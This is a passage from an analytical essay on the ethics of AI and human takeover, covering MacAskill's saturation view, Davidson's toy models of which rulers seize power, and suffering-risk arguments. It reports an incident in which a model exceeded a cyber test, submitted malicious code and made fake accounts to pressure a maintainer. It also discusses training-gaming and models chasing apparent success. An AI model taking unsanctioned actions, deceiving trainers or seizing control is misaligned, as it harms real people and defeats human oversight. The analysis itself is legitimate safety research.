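MacAskill's other follow-up, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It changes the moral standard instead of the bargain. Total utilitarianism and most of its rivals imply that the ideal future would be filled with copies of the most efficient kind of happy life. MacAskill thinks a universe of varied and excellent lives would be better, even if each life were slightly less happy.

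He pictures all possible experiences as points on a colour wheel, with similar experiences close together. Each happy experience lights up a small area around its point. The first few in an area make it much brighter, and later near-copies add less and less. The value of a world is the total brightness minus the darkness from suffering, which follows the same principle.

A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose there are ten very different kinds of good life, and g galaxies of the best kind are worth g/(g + 100). A thousand galaxies of the best kind are then worth about 0.91. If each kind gets a hundred galaxies instead, and the other nine produce a fifth less happiness per galaxy, the total value is about 4.5. A total utilitarian would still prefer the thousand galaxies of the best kind, because they contain 1,000 units of happiness rather than 820.

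On this view, disagreement could be useful. If ten groups never agreed about the good life and took a hundred galaxies each, they would produce something close to the best possible future without any hybrid good. But their projects would have to contain happy experiences, so group C's untouched galaxies would add nothing. MacAskill also suggests that copies might lose little value until there are trillions of trillions of trillions of them. If the reachable galaxies couldn't hold that many, the view would have much the same implications as total utilitarianism, and only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best.

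Critics object that "no one benefits from this variety", as Elliott Thornley puts it in a comment quoted in *The Reified Referent*, a reply to the essay. MacAskill accepts that no individual need be better off, but says his claim is about the world as a whole. Under Forethought's newsletter summary of *The Saturation View*, a reader points out the uncomfortable consequence that, if enough people have already lived in perfect bliss, giving one person the first M&M anyone has ever eaten could be better than giving the same bliss to any number of others.

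MacAskill thinks the strongest objection concerns suffering. If suffering also counts for less once there is enough of a similar kind, then in a terrible enough world, adding an enormous amount of familiar suffering along with one new, barely happy life could be better than adding nothing. If suffering adds up without limit while happiness doesn't, a tiny chance of a vast enough hell outweighs a nearly certain paradise. He sees no way to avoid both results without giving up ranking gambles by expected value.

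## One human ruler or one AI ruler: Davidson's comparison

If one person took control of the world, they would have nobody to trade with, and the future would follow their wishes alone. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025, revised May 2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking this would be worse than an AI taking control. He calls the essay a rough note and says he isn't confident in its conclusions.

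A future guided by people's idealised preferences might be attractive because humans are in charge or because it combines many people's wishes. Davidson's comparison helps to separate the two, since it keeps a human in charge but removes the combining. Some of the attraction clearly comes from the combining. In the example of the thousand galaxies, suppose that a random person rules and uses every galaxy for her own group's purpose. Each group then faces the same lottery that the parliament's delegates negotiate to avoid, and all three do worse than under Nash's bargain, even though the ruler is human. The example also assumes a random ruler, whereas people who try to seize the world are not a random sample.

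### Training compared with evolution

Evolution favoured selfishness when people could get away with it, and children learn that some selfish behaviour benefits them. A language model also learns about selfishness from human writing, but its developers then try to reward only kind, honest and helpful behaviour. They can watch everything it does and much of what it thinks, which no parent can do with a child. Davidson therefore expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He admits that superhuman AIs will be harder to supervise, but hopes developers can work up to it step by step.

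Readers on LessWrong thought the comparison in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was unfair to humans. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often offer half, so evolution and culture have not simply made them selfish. Models have also faced fewer temptations. A model that gives away money in a simulated game loses nothing, because it has no money and no use for it.

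Another reader made a more damaging objection. An AI that plans ahead has a reason to behave well in training whatever its goal is, so rewarding good behaviour may only make it better at behaving well, without improving its goal. If this is right, Davidson's comparison with evolution applies only to AIs that can't yet plan this way.

### Who would seize power

Even if the average AI is kinder than the average person, the AI that takes over may not be average, because seizing control of the world is evidence of bad values in a machine or a person. Davidson illustrates this with a graph, and adding invented numbers to it shows how strong the effect can be.

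Give every possible ruler a score for how good its values are by human standards. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a mean of 1, because of the better training, and a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what AIs will value. Only those who score below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a threshold t is

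μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area to the left of z. For humans, z is −1 and the average among those who would seize power is −1.5. For AIs, z is −0.67 and the corresponding average is 1 − 3 × 1.27 = −2.8. So AIs are better than humans on average, but the AIs that would seize power are worse than the humans who would. About 25 per cent of AIs would seize power, compared with 16 per cent of humans.

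The AI does worse than the human because its standard deviation is larger. If its standard deviation were 1, the same as the human's, an AI that seized power would average −1.4, slightly better than the human. It does worse than the human once its standard deviation exceeds about 1.25.

The model may overrate human rulers, though. Davidson points out that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that someone who took over the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. If only humans below −2.5 (about one in 160) seized power, they too would average −2.8.

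### Restraint and aims

Davidson doubts that a single score can explain who seizes power. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to seize power even if the results it wants are excellent. Most people with strong views about how the world should be don't try to conquer it, because they respect the law and other people's freedom. Seizing power may therefore be better evidence of a lack of restraint than of bad aims.

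Developers also try separately to give an AI good aims and to teach it to let people correct it or switch it off. If an AI took over, the second effort would have failed. The first might have failed too, but Davidson thinks teaching an AI to accept correction may involve difficulties that don't arise in giving it good aims.

We can add this to the model by scoring each agent on restraint as well as aims. Suppose that the least restrained 25 per cent of AIs and 16 per cent of humans seize power, as before, and that the two scores have a correlation of r. The aims scores of those who seize power then average 1 − 3.8r for AIs and −1.5r for humans.

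| Correlation between restraint and aims | Human who seizes power | AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is the original model. The AI does better if the correlation between restraint and good aims is below about 0.44, but nobody knows its actual value, which may differ between humans and AIs. Callous people tend to lack both, which suggests a fairly high correlation for humans. For AIs, it depends on whether the same problem ruined both parts of the training.

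### Cruelty, competence and work

An AI with alien goals might leave the universe empty of conscious life, which is worth about 0 on the 100-point scale. A human who wants revenge, or enjoys other people's pain, might create a future worth far less than 0. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a human ruler has a 95% chance of bringing about a future worth 10 and a 5% chance of bringing about one worth −200. The expected value is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, slightly worse than a future that is certain to be empty. Davidson thinks that sadism and vengefulness are much less likely in AIs, since developers will try not to reward them. He adds that some dictators are cruel mainly because cruelty keeps them in power, and that a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less need of it.

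One reader thought that even a cruel ruler would leave most of the universe fine, however terrible he made his own surroundings, because people rarely have strong wishes about other galaxies. If value scales linearly with resources, one ruined galaxy in 20 billion would hardly matter. But the other galaxies would have value only if the ruler let somebody use them well, and another reader expected him to strip them for energy to prolong his own life.

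Davidson considers competence a very big advantage for AIs. A superintelligence would be less likely than a human to stumble into a disastrous exchange of threats or mishandle a technology that could destroy civilisation. He accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, and any human who took over would presumably have such advice. Competence also makes an agent better at getting what it wants, so it benefits everyone else only if the agent's aims are tolerable.

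Davidson's main worry about his argument is that future AIs will spend much less of their training on being helpful and honest and much more on tasks that a computer scores, such as programming. This could give them a drive to make progress every minute, use resources efficiently and avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might run a very efficient universe with almost nothing of value in it. Davidson expects that some kindness would survive and that such AIs would still create a lot of value, even if they wasted large parts of the future. He suggests training programming models in simulated companies, where they would have colleagues and customers to treat well.

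Automated scoring can also reward the appearance of success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that seek apparent success and barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. Creating a good future is one of the hardest tasks to check.

### How kind the models turned out to be

In 2025 Davidson described current models as much nicer, more patient and more honest than people, but evidence from 2026 makes this harder to accept. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody was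 harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in scenarios where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. It did not attack less when they changed the scenario in ways that made it more likely to recognise the harm when asked. They found similar results in models from other companies.

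The model was trying to finish the task its testers had set, so its behaviour looks more like a failure of restraint than a sign of cruel aims. This fits Davidson's account of how a fairly well-meaning AI might seize power. But it also shows that a model can describe the right thing to do and then do something else, so its kind words and its answers to surveys about its preferences are weak evidence of how it would rule. As one of Davidson's readers remarked, people also talk more kindly than they act, but Davidson's argument requires AIs to be better than people at acting as kindly as they talk.

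Good character also seems to generalise less well across situations than he hoped. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training Claude to give ethical advice did improve its behaviour when it faced dilemmas itself, so poor generalisation is not inevitable. But ruling the world would differ from the training more than any of those dilemmas did.

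Mythos 5 may be unrepresentative. Anthropic found that it did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, and that biased reasoning has decreased over time in the company's models. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, although they said more often that they were being tested.

How much this evidence matters depends on which version of the model is right. Suppose we conclude from it that the average AI is no better than the average person, with a mean of 0 instead of 1. In the first version, the average for an AI that seizes power changes only from −2.8 to −3.1, because selection had already removed the kind AIs. The main difference is that 37 per cent of AIs would seize power, up from 25. In the version with separate restraint and a correlation of 0.3, the AI's average falls from −0.1 to −1.1, and the human, at −0.5, becomes the better ruler. So Davidson's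 best reason for preferring the AI also makes his conclusion more sensitive to how kind AIs are.

### Extinction and second chances

Several readers thought the essay neglected what would happen to everyone else. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, but an AI with an unintended goal might kill everyone because people were in the way. Networks often learn goals their trainers did not intend. One that was supposed to identify tumours in photographs learned to identify measuring rulers instead. This example is consistent with Davidson's argument that AIs will care about things people can understand, since a measuring ruler is an ordinary human concept. But a paperclip is too, so an AI with understandable goals could still govern terribly.

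Another reader answered that nobody knows what people would do with absolute power, because nobody has ever had it. Even conquerors have needed soldiers, workers and allies. The reader suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred. The reply was that most of what people want beyond physical comfort, whether love or fear, comes from other people, and that imitations wouldn't satisfy them. This is some protection against extinction, but it doesn't protect people from a ruler who enjoys their fear.

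A human dictatorship might at least be easier to recover from, because the ruler could die, have a change of heart or leave the world to kinder children, as has often happened in history. But a ruler with a superintelligence could ask it how to live for ever and prevent rebellion. Recovery is therefore most likely if the ruler takes over before such advice is available, whereas Davidson is mostly concerned with people who use AI to take over.

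Even if he is right, his argument gives little support to voluntarily handing power to an AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (November 2026) reported that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes this but knows of only one better alternative, which is not building superintelligent AIs at all. An AI that people chose to put in power would not have shown a lack of restraint by seizing it, so the selection effect wouldn't count against it. But people could misjudge its aims, and they would have given up the chance to reconsider.

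### One person's reflection or one AI's

Davidson mostly compares rulers as they are when they take over. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has compared what a human and an AI would want after reflection. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he wrote that choosing between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and that of a median human would be a close call, and that he would probably choose Claude's. He admitted that applying the term "CEV" to a single mind was a stretch.

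Yudkowsky replied that the model was at most a millionth of the way to equalling the human. He expects that none of its actual preferences, given unlimited options, would lead to the complicated things a person would want. He thinks Claude's pleasant manner is a role that a very different mind has learned to play. Another commenter preferred the human because a human almost certainly has experiences that matter to other humans, whereas current AIs may not.

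Hubinger preferred Claude largely because he expected it to defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what humans want. A critic answered that, by this measure, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would be better still. This is a fair point, because if Claude only passes the question back to people, the good outcome comes from their values and not from Claude's. But a ruler that reliably asked everyone would still be worth having, because it could give A, B and C the bargain that a human ruler who consulted only himself would deny them.

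## When suffering counts most: Tomasik, Sotala and Gloor

Most people in these debates regard an empty universe as an enormous loss, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might welcome it. A universe that an agent has filled with paperclips contains no happiness, but it may also contain very little pain. A future that gives people what they want would probably contain vast numbers of minds, some of which could be miserable. Control by an agent with an arbitrary goal could therefore lead to less suffering than a process that follows people's idealised preferences.

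### Where the ranking flips

Suppose that a human-guided future contains 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, measured so that a total utilitarian counts them equally. An arbitrary-goal agent's future contains no happiness and 0.5 units of suffering. If a unit of suffering weighs as much as w units of happiness, the human-guided future is worth 100 − 2w and the agent's future is worth −0.5w. They are equal when

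100 − 2w = −0.5w, so w = 100/1.5 ≈ 67

At a weight of 10, the top of MacAskill's own range, the human-guided future scores 80 and the agent's future scores −5. At a weight of 100, the human-guided future is the worse of the two, at −100 against −50. Between 50 and 67, the human-guided future is worse than an empty universe but still better than the agent's future. So someone could prefer that nobody ever settle space, yet still prefer settlement by humans to settlement by a paperclip maximiser.

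The break-even weight rises quickly if the agent's future contains more suffering. With s units of suffering, it is 100/(2 − s).

| Suffering in the agent's future | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 200 |
| 1.9 | 1,000 |
| 2 or more | None: the human-guided future is always better |

A strict negative utilitarian would choose the future with less suffering. For everyone else, the case for control by an agent with arbitrary goals depends on the agent's future containing much less suffering.

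### What each AI would build

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik points out that a rogue AI, meaning one that escapes human control and pursues an unrelated goal, would probably create new minds, even if it killed everything that can now suffer. People often imagine that the killing would end suffering. He compares a rogue AI with a "human-inspired" AI, whose goals come from human values, and guesses how much suffering each would cause. He made the figures up, in arbitrary units, and they leave out happiness. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for its prevention.

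| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of the AI that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would think crazy | −10 | – |
| Unknown ways to make the physical universe bigger | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
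| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The robots might suffer because, like animals, they would have to navigate and avoid danger, and they might need something like fear or stress to do it well. Even a robot that felt no pain when damaged might be distressed by failing at its task. The number for the experiments is large because simple models may not predict how a brain or an ecosystem behaves, so an AI that wanted to understand one might have to simulate it in detail many times. Tomasik expects a human-inspired AI to run these simulations somewhat more humanely.

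But fulfilling people's wishes would probably require many more minds than making paperclips. A paperclip lasts a long time without further work, whereas a happy simulated life needs continual computation. A running paperclip factory might follow a fixed routine with few accidents, no hunger and little need for consciousness. People might want violent games with conscious monsters to kill, or a simulated party where spiders eat insects on the ceiling without anyone noticing.

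By these totals the rogue AI causes slightly less suffering, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. If the simulations people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would cause less. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he hasn't mentioned might outweigh everything in it. Even if his totals were exact, they would give little reason to prefer the rogue AI. Scaled so that the human future has 2 units of suffering, the rogue AI's has 1.84, and the break-even weight is over 600.

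The rogue AI's goal could also make a large difference. An AI that wanted to minimise something, such as cancer, might try to shrink the universe rather than enlarge it, and Tomasik's figures would then give a total of about −60. He guesses that such goals are less common than goals to maximise something. If one rogue AI in ten had such a goal, the average would be −195.

The comparison assumes that a single AI's goal would determine what happens everywhere. Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a small set of AI systems would have so much control, because the ability to achieve goals depends on a whole economy's machines, energy and culture as well as clever software. If he is right, the amount of suffering will depend less on any one agent's values and more on competition and cooperation among many agents.

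### Indifference, narrow concern and conflict

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. A mostly happy future could still contain this much suffering. They cite an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one mind in a billion were miserable, that star alone would have 10¹⁶ miserable minds, tens of thousands of times the number of humans who have ever lived.

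An AI could cause this much suffering through indifference. Pain evolved to guide behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so, and an AI might build workers that feel pain if that made them work better. It might not give them any joy to make up for the pain. On one psychological theory, fear and anger prompt specific responses, whereas joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything their jobs required might have little reason to give them joy.

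How much suffering this would involve depends on what can suffer, which nobody knows. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would create suffering all the time without trying to. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, the AI might rarely create any.

An AI that protected humans perfectly could cause the same kind of suffering if its makers taught it to care only about humans, or only about minds very like human ones. It might then ignore the pain of its robots and of the animals in its simulations. Moret sees this danger in extrapolating only human preferences, and it applies to a human-guided future as much as to a failed one. Even a total utilitarian AI might use workers that suffer. Bostrom once estimated that each second's delay in settling space means the loss of 10¹⁴ potential lives, and an AI that took this literally might not wait for somebody to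 design workers that don't suffer.

Conflict could be worse, because an agent might then create suffering on purpose. An AI could carry out a threat by creating enormous numbers of suffering minds to extort something from an opponent who cares about them. This gives a suffering-focused person an awkward reason to prefer a universe with a single paperclip maximiser, since nobody there would care enough to be worth threatening. Threats are more likely to work if compassionate people share power with ruthless agents. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent such outcomes, recommends studying how AIs could avoid destructive conflicts. It describes this as arguably a more reliable way to reduce suffering than general work on aligning AI with human values.

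### What an aligned AI could prevent

Sotala and Gloor nevertheless recommend work on alignment. Most people don't want vast numbers of minds to suffer, so an AI that shared their values would have a reason to look for workers that can't feel pain and to avoid running cruel simulations. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to accept even a slightly less efficient design to prevent suffering.

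An aligned AI with no serious rivals could prevent unintended suffering, such as that of the fearful digital workers Assadi thinks competition might produce. It could also stop sadists from using advanced technology to torture people indefinitely, and ban games in which each player kills thousands of conscious characters.

This protection requires the AI to limit what people may do with their share of the universe. Yudkowsky worried that people might vote to let anyone do anything with their own computing power. Sotala and Gloor think that giving each living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, would practically guarantee widespread cruelty.

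### Almost the right goal

An attempt to give an AI human values might also go slightly wrong. Tomasik imagines designers who want an AI to create huge numbers of happy simulated humans. To save computing power, the AI leaves out some detail, and the simulated people develop mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would be very unlikely to make this mistake, because it would have no reason to fill the universe with anything resembling a human.

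A reversed goal would be much worse. If an AI contained an accurate measure of everything people value, and an error made it minimise that measure, it would use all its intelligence to make the world as bad as possible. A paperclip maximiser with the same error would only get rid of paperclips.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes a case from work that OpenAI's researchers published in 2019. They were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but because of a bug, it learned to produce as much of that text as it could. The case shows that a simple mistake can reverse a goal during training. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, since a model that writes awful text is easy to notice and stop.

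A less dramatic flaw would be giving too much weight to a value people once held. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned from human history could also treat something trivial as more important than pain. But mistakes can also reduce suffering. An AI with too narrow an idea of what a mind is might create far fewer minds than people wanted, and therefore fewer that suffer.

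Tomasik thinks this danger is greatest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human values but not enough to keep it under control. If people can still switch the AI off, they will probably notice the miserable minds and shut it down. Today's models learn from human writing, so if one escaped control, its goals might well be closer to these roughly human values than to those of a paperclip maximiser. That makes the worry more relevant than it was when people mostly imagined AIs with random goals. However, nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a mistake is.

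Even a small chance of a near miss can matter. Suppose a near miss would produce 50 units of suffering and no happiness, and the other two futures are as before. If an attempt at a human-guided future has a 1 per cent chance of ending this way, its expected happiness is 99 and its expected suffering is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 50 = 2.48. The break-even weight then falls from 67 to 99/(2.48 − 0.5) = 50. It is about 24 with a 5 per cent chance and about 14 with a 10 per cent chance, which is not far above MacAskill's range.

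These figures are a reason to make near misses less likely, which designers could do without giving up on human values. Sotala and Gloor suggest a simpler fallback goal for an AI that fails certain safety checks. They also mention Yudkowsky's proposal not to give an AI a complete description of human values, because a small error could turn that into a description of the worst possible world. This fits his later advice to begin with a limited system and attempt CEV afterwards. The fallback goal would also need careful thought. If the goal were to reduce suffering, a hostile AI could create suffering to control the AI trying to prevent it.

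### If kindness is cheap

One reply is that people are fairly compassionate and that compassion will cost them very little once they are rich. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that future agents will probably care about the same things we do. Sotala and Gloor quote a similar argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because this produces meat cheaply, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

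Suppose people in the human-guided future could give up 1 unit of happiness to replace most of the minds that suffer with painless designs, cutting suffering from 2 units to 0.2. Their future would then have 99 units of happiness and less suffering than the agent's future, which has 0.5 units. It would be better however much weight we give to suffering, even for a strict negative utilitarian. An indifferent agent wouldn't make the same change if it meant making one fewer paperclip.

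However, rich people have often tolerated suffering that they could afford to prevent. An essay from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, argues that atrocities have been so common that we should expect more of them, and that extreme suffering can exist alongside great abundance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives the example of the many brilliant people who know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a paper announced in July 2026, warns, as Yudkowsky did in 2004, that an AI with society's present values could make such failings permanent.

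Compassion is most likely to prevent suffering where people recognise it and have a substitute they like as much as whatever causes it. It may not help minds so unlike ours that nobody realises they can suffer. It also works badly when people value the very thing that causes the suffering, as some value wild nature or harsh punishment, because no technology can then give them what they want without the suffering. And settlers who stop to check for suffering might lose territory to others who don't.

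### Reasons to cooperate

Someone who gives suffering a weight of 100 might conclude from the first calculation that she should oppose a human-guided future. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) argues for helping people with different values when this requires little sacrifice, unless they refuse to cooperate. Its example is a fair at which two clubs promote rival text editors. Each club considers two new members for its rival as bad as losing one of its own. If a club helps organise the fair, both clubs gain 10 members. If it works on its own stall instead, it gains 15 and its rival gains none.

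A club does better by working on its own stall, whatever its rival does. But if both do this, each gains 15 members and scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, whereas if both help organise the fair, each gains 20 and scores 20 − 10 = 10. Clubs that meet every year therefore have a reason to help each other, as do people who care about their reputation or think they might one day share the other side's values.

This means that suffering-focused people should accept other people's plans to settle space, provided that the settlers work harder to reduce the suffering involved. Suppose stricter safeguards would reduce happiness by 5 units and cut suffering from 2 units to 0.4. A total utilitarian would not choose them for their own sake, because they would lower her score from 98 to 94.6. For the person who gives suffering a weight of 100, they would raise the score of the human-guided future from −100 to 55,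 far above the −50 she gives the agent-controlled future, so she could offer the total utilitarian a great deal in return.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example that works like Forethought's hybrid goods. People who want to reduce wild animal suffering choose the methods that bother deep ecologists least, and each side gets a value of 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. People can want such safeguards without holding a suffering-focused view. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes preventing vast suffering as common ground between many ethical views, including ones that give suffering no special priority.

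But suffering-focused people may have little to offer, since there are few of them and others can probably settle space without their help. They would also have to give their support first and trust settlers to keep a promise about galaxies that nobody on Earth could inspect. They would do better to ask for safeguards in the design of the first probes, while other people still want their cooperation.
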